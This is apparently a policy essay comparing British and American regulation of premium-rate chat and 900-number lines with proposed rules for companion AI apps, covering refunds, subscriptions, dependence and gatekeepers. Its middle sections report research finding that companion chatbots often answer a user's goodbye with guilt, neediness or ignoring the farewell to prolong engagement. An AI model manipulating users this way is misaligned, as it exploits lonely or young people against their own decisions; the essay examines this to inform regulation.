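By December 1992 the group chat lines had gone. Lewis told Parliament that the compensation scheme had priced them out of the market (Hansard (1992)). The Independent's *Telecommunications* reported that live chat lines were "effectively banned" after companies failed to pay into the fund. Both accounts can be true, because a company that could not afford the contribution could not operate, but neither shows whether the contribution was fair.

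If Lewis was right that most chat-line income came from calls the subscriber had not authorised, the trade could not have survived paying a fair contribution to the fund. If 60% of the charges on a line were unauthorised and the fund repaid them all, the provider and the phone company would keep 40% of their income but still have to cover all their costs. If such a business closed, that would show the fund had worked. If only 2% of charges were unauthorised, a fair contribution would have been about 2% of income, and few firms would have closed because of it.

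The amounts the fund collected and paid out could settle this. In June 1992 an MP asked for both figures and for an explanation of how the contributions had been set. The minister replied that the funds belonged to independent trustees and that the MP should ask them (Hansard (1992)).

The live one-to-one lines are an imperfect comparison. They too had to support a compensation scheme, and Carsberg withdrew recognition of their code from 1 August 1990, so they could not continue without a new one (Hansard (1990)). They survived, and Lewis said in December 1992 that their number had grown in some parts of the country, partly because the group lines had left a gap. A duty to compensate was therefore not enough by itself to close a chat service. Group lines may have generated more claims, because they attracted teenagers living at home. They had also been shut for ten months before the new codes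 took effect, so any firm that wanted to reopen had to raise its contribution before it had any customers.

On this evidence, the fund addressed a real harm but worked in practice as a ban on group lines, which ended even though the Commission had said the harm did not justify ending them. If BT did keep the scheme quiet, subscribers probably made few claims, which would mean that the size of the required contributions, rather than the cost of refunds, drove firms out.

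Callers moved to virtual chat lines, which fell outside the scheme because they were not live. According to The Independent, these lines received more than 15 million calls a year, worth £30 million. In half a year ICSTIS received 210 complaints, 55 of them about high bills and alleged unauthorised use. If each of those 55 complaints had involved £1,000, full refunds would have cost £55,000, or under 0.4% of the roughly £15 million callers spent in that time. With ten times as many valid claims of that size, refunds would still have cost less than 4%.

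ICSTIS proposed a simpler remedy for these lines. If a provider and a customer could not settle a dispute, ICSTIS could order the provider to compensate the customer. Firms would not have to pay in advance or pay for a competitor's misconduct. ICSTIS also relied on limiting the bill, first with the £10 warnings and later with a draft rule that would end virtual chat at £10 unless the user chose to continue. The draft rule appears in Ofcom's *Approval of the ICSTIS Code of Practice (11th Edition)*.

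### Refunds for companion AI customers today

Someone who buys a companion subscription or credits on an iPhone asks Apple for a refund, and Apple decides. It may ask the developer how much of the purchase the customer has used. Google refunds many purchases if the customer asks within 48 hours, and after that it generally sends customers to the developer. Google gives customers 120 days to report an unauthorised charge. Evidence of use counts against the customers most likely to regret their spending, such as someone who talked to a companion every night for a month and so used everything they paid for.

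A customer who paid the company directly by credit card can dispute the charge with the bank. Congress modelled the 900-number procedure on American credit card law, so the rights are similar. The customer has 60 days to complain, and the bank must decide within two billing cycles or 90 days. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but if a parent gave a child the card or left it saved on a shared tablet, the bank may treat the child's purchase as authorised. Sellers complain about "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute charges they did make, much as 900-number providers complained about customers who repeatedly disputed charges.

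The FTC has changed its approach to purchases by children considerably since it wrote the 900-Number Rule. In FTC v. Verity it pursued companies that billed line subscribers for access to adult websites that other people had used. In 2014 it brought cases over games in which children bought virtual items with their parents' accounts. It said Apple had not told parents that entering a password let a child keep buying for 15 minutes. One girl spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, and Google, which allowed 30 minutes, agreed to refund at least $19 million. Amazon fought its case, lost in 2016 and then agreed to a refund programme covering more than $70 million of charges.

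These cases rested on the theory that charging an account holder without their express, informed consent is an unfair practice. The company therefore had to show that the parent had agreed, whereas before the parent had to show that the bill contained an error. But only the FTC can enforce this law, so a parent with a single $200 bill depends on a refund policy or on the agency taking up the problem. The Apple settlement also addressed the problem that BT's silence had created. Apple had to pay the FTC any part of the $32.5 million that customers didn't claim, so it had nothing to gain from keeping refunds quiet.

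Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million for refunds over unwanted purchases, and by mid-2025 the FTC had sent nearly $200 million of it to players. According to the FTC, Epic had locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies, so they lost access to everything they had bought. The settlement forbids this. A companion company could do more harm by closing the account of a customer who disputes a £20 credit purchase, because the customer would also lose a character that remembers years of conversation.

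Under the 1992 telephone rule, a phone company could stop a non-payer from calling 900 numbers but could not cut off their ordinary telephone service. A similar rule for companion AI would let a company refuse to sell more credits or premium features during a dispute, but require it to keep the customer's existing conversations and let them download a copy. Apple or Google could block further companion purchases but not lock the customer out of their email and photographs.

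### Leaving a subscription

Most companion customers pay monthly, so being able to cancel often matters more to them than a refund. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 American law, requires online sellers to disclose the terms of an automatic renewal, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC tried to make these requirements more specific with a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required cancelling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis, but the 2010 law still applies. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

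Britain's forthcoming subscription rules give customers a 14-day cooling-off period when a contract begins and another after some renewals, such as the end of a free trial. Two weeks is enough time to notice an unwanted charge, but it may not be long enough to notice an unhealthy attachment to a companion AI. Chat-line customers had no subscription to cancel because they bought each call separately.

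People who subscribe through an app store can cancel in their phone's settings without opening the app. Those who subscribe on a company's website may have to cancel there, and the company could require them to tell the character first. The cancel button, like a spending notice, should therefore be outside the chat. This would cost companies little and help dependent users without anyone having to prove their dependence.

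### A compensation fund for dependence

A companion AI compensation fund modelled on the British one would pay few claims if it covered only unauthorised spending, because Apple, Google and the banks already refund much of that and most users have their own account. The more serious complaint is that a user who agreed to every charge became dependent, withdrew from other people or came to harm.

The British adjudicator had to decide a yes-or-no question, whether the subscriber had allowed the call. An adjudicator of dependence on a companion AI would have to decide whether the companion had made the user's life worse or had comforted someone whose life was already going badly. It was reasonable to give customers the benefit of the doubt about who had used the telephone, but doing the same about the causes of loneliness would entitle nearly every unhappy user to payment.

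The company's stored conversations would be far better evidence than a phone bill, but the claimant would have to let a stranger read them. Many adults did not want even to tell BT that they used sex lines. To prevent repeated claims, a fund would probably also close the account after paying out, as the FCC let phone companies block customers who did not pay. This would discourage dependent users from claiming, because those with the strongest claims would be the least willing to lose the companion.

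Refunding the price would also do little to compensate for the harm. A year of Maoxiang costs 300 yuan, a little over $40, however many hours the user spends on it. An adjudicator who wanted to compensate someone for a lost job or a breakdown would need to award thousands of dollars, and the bill would not help them set the amount.

Nobody could set the contributions with confidence either. Character.AI, for example, had 12 million users and revenue of about $64 million a year. If one user in 10,000 received $1,000, the claims would cost $1.2 million, or about 2% of revenue. If one in 1,000 did, they would cost $12 million, or about 19%, and Character.AI was already losing money. A regulator that guessed too high would drive companies out of business, as seems to have happened with the group chat lines, and a company the size of ByteDance would be the most likely to survive.

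A bond suits the largest claims better. Each company would set aside its own money, or buy insurance, to pay court judgments against it. The Character.AI bankruptcy shows why this could be useful, because families suing over a death generally have to queue with other unsecured creditors, and a bond would reserve money for them. A bond is also fairer than a shared fund, since careful companies would not pay for careless ones. The cost would still fall hardest on small firms. A $5 million bond would have taken nearly a month of Character.AI's revenue, so a regulator would do better to scale it to a company's number of users and let it build up over a year or two.

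British gambling regulation offers a closer model for dealing with dependence than the chat-line fund. Since April 2025 gambling companies have paid a compulsory levy, which for most online operators is 1.1% of what they keep after paying winnings. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year across the industry for research, prevention and treatment. It pays for help without anyone having to prove which company caused a person's problem. At the same rate, companion apps earning $600 million a year would contribute $6.6 million, enough for 4,400 courses of therapy if each cost $1,500.

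Customers could still get the benefit of the doubt in a narrower set of refund disputes, those over facts that the company should have recorded. A customer might say that a child was using the account, that they had already asked to cancel, or that the app had let them spend beyond a limit they had set. The company would have to produce its records or return the money. It would pay its own refunds, as ICSTIS proposed for virtual chat lines, and the amount in dispute would be the credits actually spent. This would have covered most of what the British fund was for, without requiring a company to pay before anyone had complained.

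## Rules against prolonging calls and exploiting vulnerable callers

Refunds and compensation dealt with money callers had already lost, but British regulators also made rules about the conversation itself. Providers could not prolong calls or take unfair advantage of vulnerable people. These rules address the main complaint about companion AI, that companies profit from people's attachment, more directly than price announcements do. However, regulators seem to have used them mostly against services other than chat lines.

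### Clauses on prolonging and vulnerability

In 2006 ICSTIS submitted a new draft of its code, which Ofcom published for comment. Under the draft's fairness rules, services "must not be unreasonably prolonged or delayed", and providers could not exploit "any characteristic or circumstance which may make consumers vulnerable". The word "circumstance" extended the protection beyond lasting conditions such as dementia to temporary troubles such as bereavement.

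The draft did not define "unreasonably". The word is easy to apply to a recorded horoscope that takes three minutes to reach the caller's star sign. A conversation has no set length, so it is hard to say when it has gone on unreasonably long, especially if the caller is enjoying it and wants it to continue.

The draft was stricter about services aimed at children under 16. Providers could not exploit a child's "credulity, lack of experience or sense of loyalty", or encourage the child to use the same service again. A companion app that told a 12-year-old that her friend missed her and wanted her to come back would break both rules.

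ICSTIS later became PhonepayPlus, whose *Code of Practice 2015* (2015) kept the ban on unreasonable prolonging. It also required providers to identify excessive use promptly and tell the customer about it. They did not have to stop the service, and the code gave no figure for "excessive". Another clause barred services from causing an unreasonable sense of fear, anxiety or distress.

The 2015 code also made the vulnerability rule easier to enforce. A provider broke the rule if its service took unfair advantage of vulnerable people and it could reasonably have foreseen that risk. PhonepayPlus' *Code of Practice 2016* (2016) repeated the clause. The Communications Consumer Panel (2016), a statutory body that represents consumers, was pleased that the regulator no longer had to prove intent. It wanted PhonepayPlus to add mental illness and relationship breakdown to its guidance as causes of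 vulnerability, and regretted that the guidance did not encourage spending caps. Ofcom's 2024 order, which replaced the code, kept requirements about vulnerable consumers.

The foreseeability test would suit companion AI. A chat-line operator might have had to guess from a caller's voice that he had just lost his wife, but a companion AI may have weeks of messages about her death. A company with those messages could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

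### Rulings against other services

Rulings that applied these clauses to a chat, psychic or sex line are hard to find. The reported cases on vulnerability concern other trades. PhonepayPlus fined the company Churchcastle £800,000, its largest fine at the time, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, for sending misleading personalised letters that encouraged elderly people to ring premium-rate numbers about word-search competitions. Some pensioners ran up bills of hundreds of pounds.

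PhonepayPlus's successor, the Phone-paid Services Authority, found that Peter Jones, a sole trader, had breached the rewritten vulnerability rule. Wiggin's *Phonepaid Services Authority fines provider who took advantage of vulnerable consumers* explains that Jones charged people 7p a minute, plus their phone company's access charge, to connect them to organisations including government benefit lines, which were usually free to call. One customer paid more than £100.

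In both cases the regulator could use evidence from outside any conversation, such as a misleading letter or a charge for a free number. To prove that a chat line had exploited a lonely caller, it would have needed to listen to the call and decide when friendliness had become exploitation.

Psychic lines could easily escape the rules against such exploitation. openDemocracy's *Psychic TV* describes a woman who rang a television psychic just after one in the morning, at £1.50 a minute, in tears because her partner had left her. The psychic told her he would come back. British advertising rules barred such channels from giving individuals life-changing advice or encouraging excessive use. Ofcom told the journalist that it acted when it found harmful advice, but knew of no evidence that psychic services caused moral harm.

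Regulators did punish psychic services, though usually for other reasons. HuffPost's *British Psychic TV Channels Fined For Not Telling Viewers It's All B.S* reports a fine equivalent to $19,079 for Psychic Today, which had claimed on air that its readings were accurate. The Irish regulator ComReg found in *Findings of Non-Compliance with the Premium Rate Services (“PRS”) Licence Conditions* (2015) that the company behind a tarot line charging €2.44 a minute had failed to cut off some calls at €60, which a caller would reach in just under 25 minutes, and may have misled customers about when charges began. Televised chat lines usually got into trouble for being too explicit, according to The Register (2013).

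Clearcast's *NOG 22. Premium Rate Telephone Services*, guidance for British television advertisers, includes a rule that advertisements must warn viewers if a call normally lasts five minutes or more. The rule covers services such as tips lines but exempts live and virtual chat, the services most likely to keep people talking. The exemption may reflect the separate spending reminders for those services.

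### How operators kept callers talking

Phone-sex companies paid and trained their staff in ways that encouraged long calls. *Lip Service on the Fantasy Lines* (1995), the linguist Kira Hall's study of the San Francisco trade in 1991, draws on interviews with twelve people, nine of whom took calls. Operators on live lines earned money by the minute. Most of the operators she interviewed worked for companies owned by women, which they said treated them better than companies owned by men.

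Hall quotes the training manual of 970-LIVE, a New York service owned by men. The manual suggested outlandish sexual fantasies under the heading "Ways to keep callers interested". If the caller wanted clean conversation, the operator was to tell a story from a film, television programme or book and "Insist that it happened." The manual also told operators to ask callers about themselves, seem interested in each one and never be the first to mention sex.

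An operator whom Hall calls Rachel could spend about five minutes describing her own body, which would have cost the caller $10 at the common price of $2 a minute. Rachel said that this was "not just wasting time", because callers needed a picture of the woman they were talking to. She probably meant it, and the description probably did improve the call. But it also raised the bill, and a regulator applying the word "unreasonably" would have had to separate the two effects.

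Other companies rewarded long calls more directly. For *Lust Cause*, Phoenix New Times interviewed former operators in Arizona, including one who used the name Madame X. Her first employer gave bonuses and free long-distance calls to staff who maintained a set average call length. After a larger company took over, operators had to hang up on underage callers, but each of those calls allegedly counted as zero minutes in the operator's average, so the pay system penalised operators for following the rule. An operator who had taken eleven calls averaging ten minutes would see her average fall to 9.2 minutes after hanging up on one child.

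Madame X earned about $6.40 an hour and estimated that she brought in $2,000 to $3,000 on a good night. The higher figure is implausible, because even eight hours of continuous talk at the top price of $5 a minute would have produced only $2,400. At the lower figure, she would have received less than 3% of what her callers paid, so most of the gain from a longer call went to the company.

According to a phone-sex worker's account in the *Side Hustle Series* on the personal finance blog Budgets Are Sexy, operators are typically paid 25 cents a minute, and only while they are talking. In a five-hour shift with 200 minutes of calls, the other 100 minutes were unpaid. More recent platforms also reward operators for repeat callers. An operator who spoke to Chatelaine took about four months to build up ten regular callers on a site that featured its top performers more prominently.

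The sociologist Amy Flowers worked as a phone-sex operator and interviewed others for *The Fantasy Factory* (1998). Chris Routledge writes in the encyclopedia entry *Phone Sex* that Flowers thought the companies were selling the fantasy of human intimacy more than sex. A phone-sex worker writing in The Free Press described making a living from callers' yearning for connection. Operators could also see a benefit in the work, as when Madame X said that some of her callers were disabled men who never left their homes and had no other outlet.

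These accounts give better evidence of the incentive and the methods than of harm to callers. The evidence that people became dependent on chat lines is mostly individual cases, such as the £19,000 bill a British firm received because of one employee's obsession. The size of a bill is a poor measure of dependence, because a lonely person with little money might call every day and hang up after two minutes.

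### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Researchers can test directly whether companion AI tries to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined six apps, including Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. They had a GPT model play the user. After the companion had replied to four messages, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app and sorted the manipulative replies into six types by hand.

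Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user to answer a question, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back. Across five of the apps, about 37% of replies contained at least one of these tactics, and the rate was above half on PolyBuzz and Talkie. Replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, contained none.

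The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who talked to a chatbot, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The effect was probably smaller than that sounds, since most people stop typing after a plain goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages.

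The study does not show that a company deliberately made its chatbot behave this way. A language model can learn clingy replies from fiction, or from training that rewards longer conversations. The old vulnerability rule required a regulator to prove intent, which this uncertainty would have made difficult. The uncertainty matters much less under a foreseeability test, because a company can run the same experiment on its own product.

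The simulated users also had no history with their companions, so the results may not apply to someone who has used an app for a year. A long-term user may recognise the tactic and ignore it, or may care far more about hurting the character's feelings.

### Loneliness and dependence

Short conversations with an AI companion seem to make people feel less lonely. In experiments that De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025, a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants who used a companion daily for a week also felt less lonely after each session. A week is too short to show whether they saw more or less of other people afterwards.

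In a longer trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day or playing word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. This weakens the claim that ordinary use soon drives people away from their friends, though a trial of this size could miss a small effect or a severe one confined to a few people.

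Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. Participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

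A 2025 survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. People who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. Regulators should worry about this group, but the survey cannot show that the app caused their lower wellbeing.

In the trial most relevant to regulators, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied 3,532 people and varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but their enjoyment declined while signs of attachment grew. Moderate relationship-seeking produced the most attachment. After a month, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

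If that result holds for commercial companions, users can want a product more while enjoying it less, as happens with some addictive products. It also suggests that banning only the most extreme behaviour would still allow the most effective level. But the experiment lasted one month and used a model built for research, and attachment is not harmful in itself, since people also become attached to friends, pets and novels.

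Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide or acting on such thoughts. The survey relied on the students' own accounts and had no comparison group. Families have sued companion AI companies over users' deaths. Neither the survey nor the lawsuits give a rate, so they cannot show whether companion AIs prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

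### The Replika change of 2023

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 was an unplanned test of users' attachment to its characters. Its maker, Luka, had advertised the feature, and people had paid about $70 a year for romantic relationships that included it. After the change, characters that had been sexually affectionate avoided the subject. Users on Reddit described grief, and moderators posted suicide prevention information.

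De Freitas and colleagues studied what customers felt they had lost in the episode, using surveys, experiments and Reddit posts from before and after the change. Many users felt their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this most strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. In a separate survey, users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to their best human friend.

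The study shows that some adults formed attachments strong enough to cause distress when a company altered its product overnight, although Reddit posters are probably more attached than the average customer, and angry people post more than contented ones. No telephone rule dealt with this, because a caller who lost a favourite operator usually lost her when she changed jobs, whereas a companion company can change every customer's partner at once.

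The episode can support either side of the argument over regulation. The users' distress shows how much power the company had over them, but also that removing a feature to protect people can hurt them.

### The meter and the subscription

A chat line earned more from a longer call even if the caller never rang again, so it had reason to prolong any call, including one the caller would regret. The cost at least appeared on the bill, and the 2006 draft code required services reached by computer over a dial-up connection to show it sooner, with a running clock of the total cost.

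With a flat subscription, a company gains from users' attachment through renewals. Suppose a companion costs $10 a month and one subscriber in five cancels each month. The average subscriber then stays for five months and pays $50. If stronger attachment cuts cancellations to one in ten, the average stay doubles to ten months and the company receives $100. The monthly bill is $10 in both cases, so users can't see the difference from it.

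Subscriptions can also discourage crude manipulation. In the farewell experiments, the tactics that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the service, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a reason to remove these tactics. That reason is weaker if the company earns money from advertisements or message credits, because extra messages bring in revenue straight away, as extra minutes did on telephone chat lines. The experiments also measured only what participants said they would do, and someone attached to a character may resent the tactics but renew anyway.

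Software also makes it easier to learn what keeps customers. A companion company can try two versions of a reply on thousands of users and use whichever leads to more renewals, without any employee deciding to exploit anyone.

### Bans on engagement features for minors

Most of the twelve state companion AI laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed require reasonable measures to protect minors against techniques that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. They generally also require tools that let parents manage privacy settings and screen time.

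Washington's unusually specific law lists manipulative techniques, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment, prompting a child to return for emotional support, and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. The list also includes simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. This last technique matches several of the tactics in the farewell study almost exactly.

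Early versions of California's SB 243 would have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Most of the state laws are not yet in force, so there are no results to judge.

Laws will be easiest to enforce where they specify both the banned behaviour and the moment when it is banned. A state attorney general could repeat the farewell test by opening accounts as a 15-year-old, saying goodbye 200 times and counting the replies that break the law. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. This would be much easier than it was for a British regulator to decide whether a chat-line call had lasted too long.

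A general ban on "maximising engagement" will be harder to apply. A companion that remembers a child's dog keeps the child interested, but good teachers do this too. Companies could claim that a feature improves the conversation, as Rachel did of her five-minute description, and they would often be partly right. Courts will have to decide what counts as "reasonable" under these laws, just as British regulators had to decide what counted as "unreasonably".

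### Extending the bans to adults

Adults have less protection, because most of the rules on manipulation cover only minors. All twelve state laws require providers to tell adults that they are talking to software and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Washington also requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

Two other jurisdictions have gone further on paper. China's draft rules of December 2025 barred providers from designing services to addict users of any age, control their psychology or replace human contact. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That second ban may not cover a lonely adult who is healthy and solvent,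 and guilt about ending a single conversation would seldom amount to significant harm.

The case against extending the bans is that adults should be free to decide what comforts them. They generally know that a companion is software, and many pay because it is affectionate. Ofcom heard the same argument in its 2009 research on psychic television. Hardly any participants believed in the product, but most thought it had a right to exist and disliked the idea of a "nanny state". Some also said the service would attract people who needed counselling. Banning affectionate chatbots for adults would take them away from the many who manage their use well, and could repeat the distress of Replika's customers on a larger scale.

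This is a strong argument against banning affection, memory or sexual role-play for adults, but a weak defence of manipulative farewells. A person who says goodbye has made a decision, and a reply designed to make them feel guilty interferes with it. The experiments found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, so the extra minutes are poor evidence of what they wanted. Regulators already protect adults who are trying to leave other services, and doing so does not insult their judgment. Ofcom fined Virgin Media £28 million for making it unreasonably difficult for customers to cancel, according to Duane Morris' *Don't hang up on compliance*.

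Some adults want a jealous or clinging character, as some readers of romantic fiction do. A rule could allow this if the user chose it in the app's settings before the conversation and had a plain control outside the chat to turn it off. By default, the companion would say goodbye and stop. Since most people keep default settings, this would protect far more users than a setting that lonely people had to find for themselves.

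In the United States, such a rule would face the same free-speech objection as New York's law for minors. A law barring further messages and notifications after a goodbye until the user returns would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one banning particular emotions from the text, but it would still allow one guilt-inducing farewell.

The British duty to identify excessive use could also apply to adults without restricting their use. Once a user passed a set amount of time, perhaps three hours a day for two weeks, the company would have to show them their hours and offer a daily limit. It could do this using only session lengths, without searching intimate conversations for signs of loneliness. A duty to detect vulnerability from messages would find more people in trouble, but the company or its software would have to examine everyone's private messages for that purpose.

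Any rule that changes how existing companions behave should also require companies to notify users in advance. Luka changed its customers' companions without warning. A company could give several weeks' notice, explain what will change and let users save their conversations first.

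## Phone companies, app stores and card networks as gatekeepers

Rules about how a conversation may go depend on the provider's willingness to follow them, and many telephone providers were small firms that could close and reopen under another name. Phone companies could not do that. Three long-distance companies, AT&T, MCI and Sprint, dominated the market in the United States, and BT dominated it in Britain. Every paid call crossed a phone company's network, and a provider that charged through the phone bill earned nothing until the phone company paid it. Regulators in both countries therefore made phone companies responsible for some of what providers did.

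### What American phone companies had to do

The FCC issued its first rules for 900 numbers in 1991, a year before Congress acted. Local phone companies had to let customers block 900 numbers wherever the equipment allowed it. *Interstate Pay-Per-Call and Other Information Services* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the later version of the rules. Blocking was free for everyone in the last two months of 1993. After that, it was free for 60 days from the date a customer got a new number. At other times the company could charge a reasonable one-time fee. Customers had to ask in writing to remove a block.

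Households could call 900 numbers unless they asked for a block, which was free only for a limited period. A parent who first learned about the lines from a bill, years after the telephone was installed, might have to pay for the block. The block also covered every 900 number, so a household could not block the sex lines and still call for the weather.

A phone company that assigned a 900 number also had to make the provider promise, by contract or published terms, to follow the FTC's rules on prices and preambles. If a programme broke those rules, the phone company had to send the provider a written notice, allow between seven and 14 days to fix the problem, and then cut off the programme if it still broke them. The company also could not bill customers for calls that it knew, or should have known, were unlawful.

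Anyone could ask the phone company for a free list of the paid services it carried, with their prices and the providers' names and addresses. None of this required the company to listen to calls. It had to act on what it learned, usually from complaints, so a provider whose customers were too embarrassed to complain faced little risk of action.

### Refusing to bill

AT&T went further on its own. To end phone sex on its lines, it decided in early 1988 to stop paying any company for calls to its 900 numbers. Christianity Today reported that the decision needed the FCC's approval and would also have cut off payments for opinion polls, sports results and consumer tips. By November, AT&T was planning a replacement called MultiQuest, which the Los Angeles Times' *American Telephone & Telegraph plans to offer* (1988) described as a source of legal, medical and financial information.

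MCI stopped billing for sex lines in May 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI Will Stop Handling Billing for Phone Sex Lines*, AT&T said it had not billed for them since 1987, and Sprint said it never had. MCI's new policy covered live and recorded programmes that offered "sexual stimulation or sexual arousal". Federal law still required the companies to carry these calls unless they were obscene or otherwise illegal, but nothing required them to collect the money.

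Many sex lines used smaller carriers or charged callers' credit cards, so the refusals changed how people paid for phone sex more than whether they could buy it. The refusals probably reduced impulse calls, and calls by children without a card number, for the reasons that made the FCC accept credit cards as an age check.

AT&T gave up the rest of the business a decade later. Schwartz (2002) reported for the Associated Press that the company had stopped billing for new 900 customers on 1 January 2002 and planned to stop for all of them at the end of that year. One large customer said that AT&T charged 35 cents a minute to carry a call and 12% of the price to bill it. At those rates, AT&T would receive about $9.50 of the $49.90 charged for a ten-minute call to a psychic at $4.99 a minute.

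AT&T's spokeswoman called the decision mainly financial but accepted that the seedy reputation of some services had probably played a part. Albert Angel, whose company ran 900 lines for the Weather Channel and state lotteries, blamed chargebacks, the charges that customers refused to pay. He said that people often denied making a call once a spouse had seen the bill, and that AT&T had not screened the companies it dealt with. AT&T's 1990 contract already let it remove any 900 charge that a caller disputed or would not pay, according to the document held by the FEC. Customers could therefore get refunds easily, which made the business hard to run.

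### The customers nobody was trying to stop

AT&T kept a "business-only" 900 service for a little longer. Banks used it to let callers find out whether a cheque would clear, employers used it to confirm job histories, and the state of Delaware sold company information through it. Many local phone companies had blocked ordinary 900 numbers at their exchanges because of the entertainment lines, but they let through two prefixes AT&T had reserved for business.

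In April 2003 AT&T asked to close this service as well. It expected revenue of $50,000 to $55,000 in December 2003 against monthly costs of $500,000. Its customers objected that they could not take their 900 numbers to another carrier, so numbers that callers had used for years would stop working. In *AT&T Communications' Application to Discontinue Domestic Telecommunications Services* (2003), the FCC allowed the closure but delayed it until 14 February 2004, six weeks later than AT&T wanted. AT&T also agreed to lengthen the free message at the start of each call from 18 seconds to 28, so that businesses could announce their new numbers.

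The figures show how a gatekeeper's withdrawal affects people who had nothing to do with the original complaint. They are not evidence that 900 numbers as a whole were losing money in 2002, because they describe a service that most customers had already left.

### Why 900 numbers declined

The FCC's *Policies and Rules Governing Interstate Pay-Per-Call and Other Information Services* (2004) measured the decline in 900 numbers by counting blocks of 10,000 numbers that share the same three digits after 900. The count fell 54%, from a peak of 447 in 1999 to 206 by the end of 2002, though a footnote gives a slightly lower figure for 1999.

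| Year | 900 number blocks assigned | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 445 | |
| 2000 | 311 | Administrator took back 134 |
| 2001 | 228 | Administrator took back 84 and assigned 1 |
| 2002 | 206 | Net loss of 22 |

More than nine-tenths of the fall came before 2002, so AT&T's withdrawal that year can't explain most of it. The figures count blocks of numbers rather than calls, so they show that the business shrank but are a poor guide to when. Phone companies may have stopped using many of the 218 reclaimed blocks long before the organisation that manages North American telephone numbers took them back. In about half of the remaining blocks held by American carriers, customers were using no more than 35% of the numbers.

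By November 1991 growth had already "cooled off a lot", largely because of bad service and complaints, according to an analyst at the research firm Link Resources. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that his firm had cut its forecast of 1992 sales from $1.2 billion to less than $900 million. Hardly any households had web access then, so the internet cannot have caused that first slowdown.

The internet better explains what happened after 1999. A website could offer sexual pictures and conversation, often free, while a phone line charged several dollars a minute. But providers gave the FCC other reasons for leaving 900 numbers, including phone companies' habit of forgiving disputed charges. Sprint had closed its office for these services in the mid-1990s, Verizon had asked to stop serving providers in New York in 1998, and MCI was not accepting new applications. Some providers had moved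 to other kinds of numbers.

Paid voice services also shrank in Britain, which had the internet too. Ofcom reported that revenue from the main premium-rate number ranges fell by £17.9 million in the year to 2023/24. But British phone companies kept billing for other firms, while the American 900 system itself withered. Although the two countries' mobile markets also differed, the comparison suggests that American services lost callers to the internet, then lost the means of charging those who remained when carriers withdrew.

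### Registration, partner checks and the 30-day hold in Britain

British regulators tried to keep phone companies in the business but make them more careful. In 2004 fraudulent "diallers", programs that secretly connected a computer to an expensive number, prompted a government review. It found that phone companies were competing for providers by paying them quickly, often once or twice a week. Some providers were paid up to three months before the customer saw a bill. By the time ICSTIS, then the regulator, had received complaints and ruled on them, the provider might have vanished or have no assets left to pay a fine.

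Ofcom's *Notification of approval of an emergency code amendment to the ICSTIS Code* (2005) barred phone companies from paying a provider until at least 30 days after the call, and let ICSTIS order them to keep the money while it investigated. Several companies wanted exceptions for reputable providers. Ofcom refused, because a company that paid early would have kept winning business from those that waited. Orange said it had delayed payments this way for years.

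The 30-day hold was a compromise. A customer billed quarterly might not discover a call from the start of the quarter until long after the hold had ended, so the rule depended on the phone company noticing odd traffic or other customers complaining sooner. Ofcom kept the rule in 2024, arguing that customers or networks would probably detect harmful activity within 30 days. That argument is more plausible now that most spending is on mobiles and customers get receipts, though Ofcom gave no figures for money recovered.

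Providers must also register at least five working days before they start, and Ofcom publishes their details, according to its guide *Operating a premium rate service* (2025). A phone company may not deal with an unregistered provider unless that provider is exempt. Before signing a contract, it must assess the risk to consumers, which includes checking the other firm's legal record and ability to pay its debts. The phone company must suspend the arrangement if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

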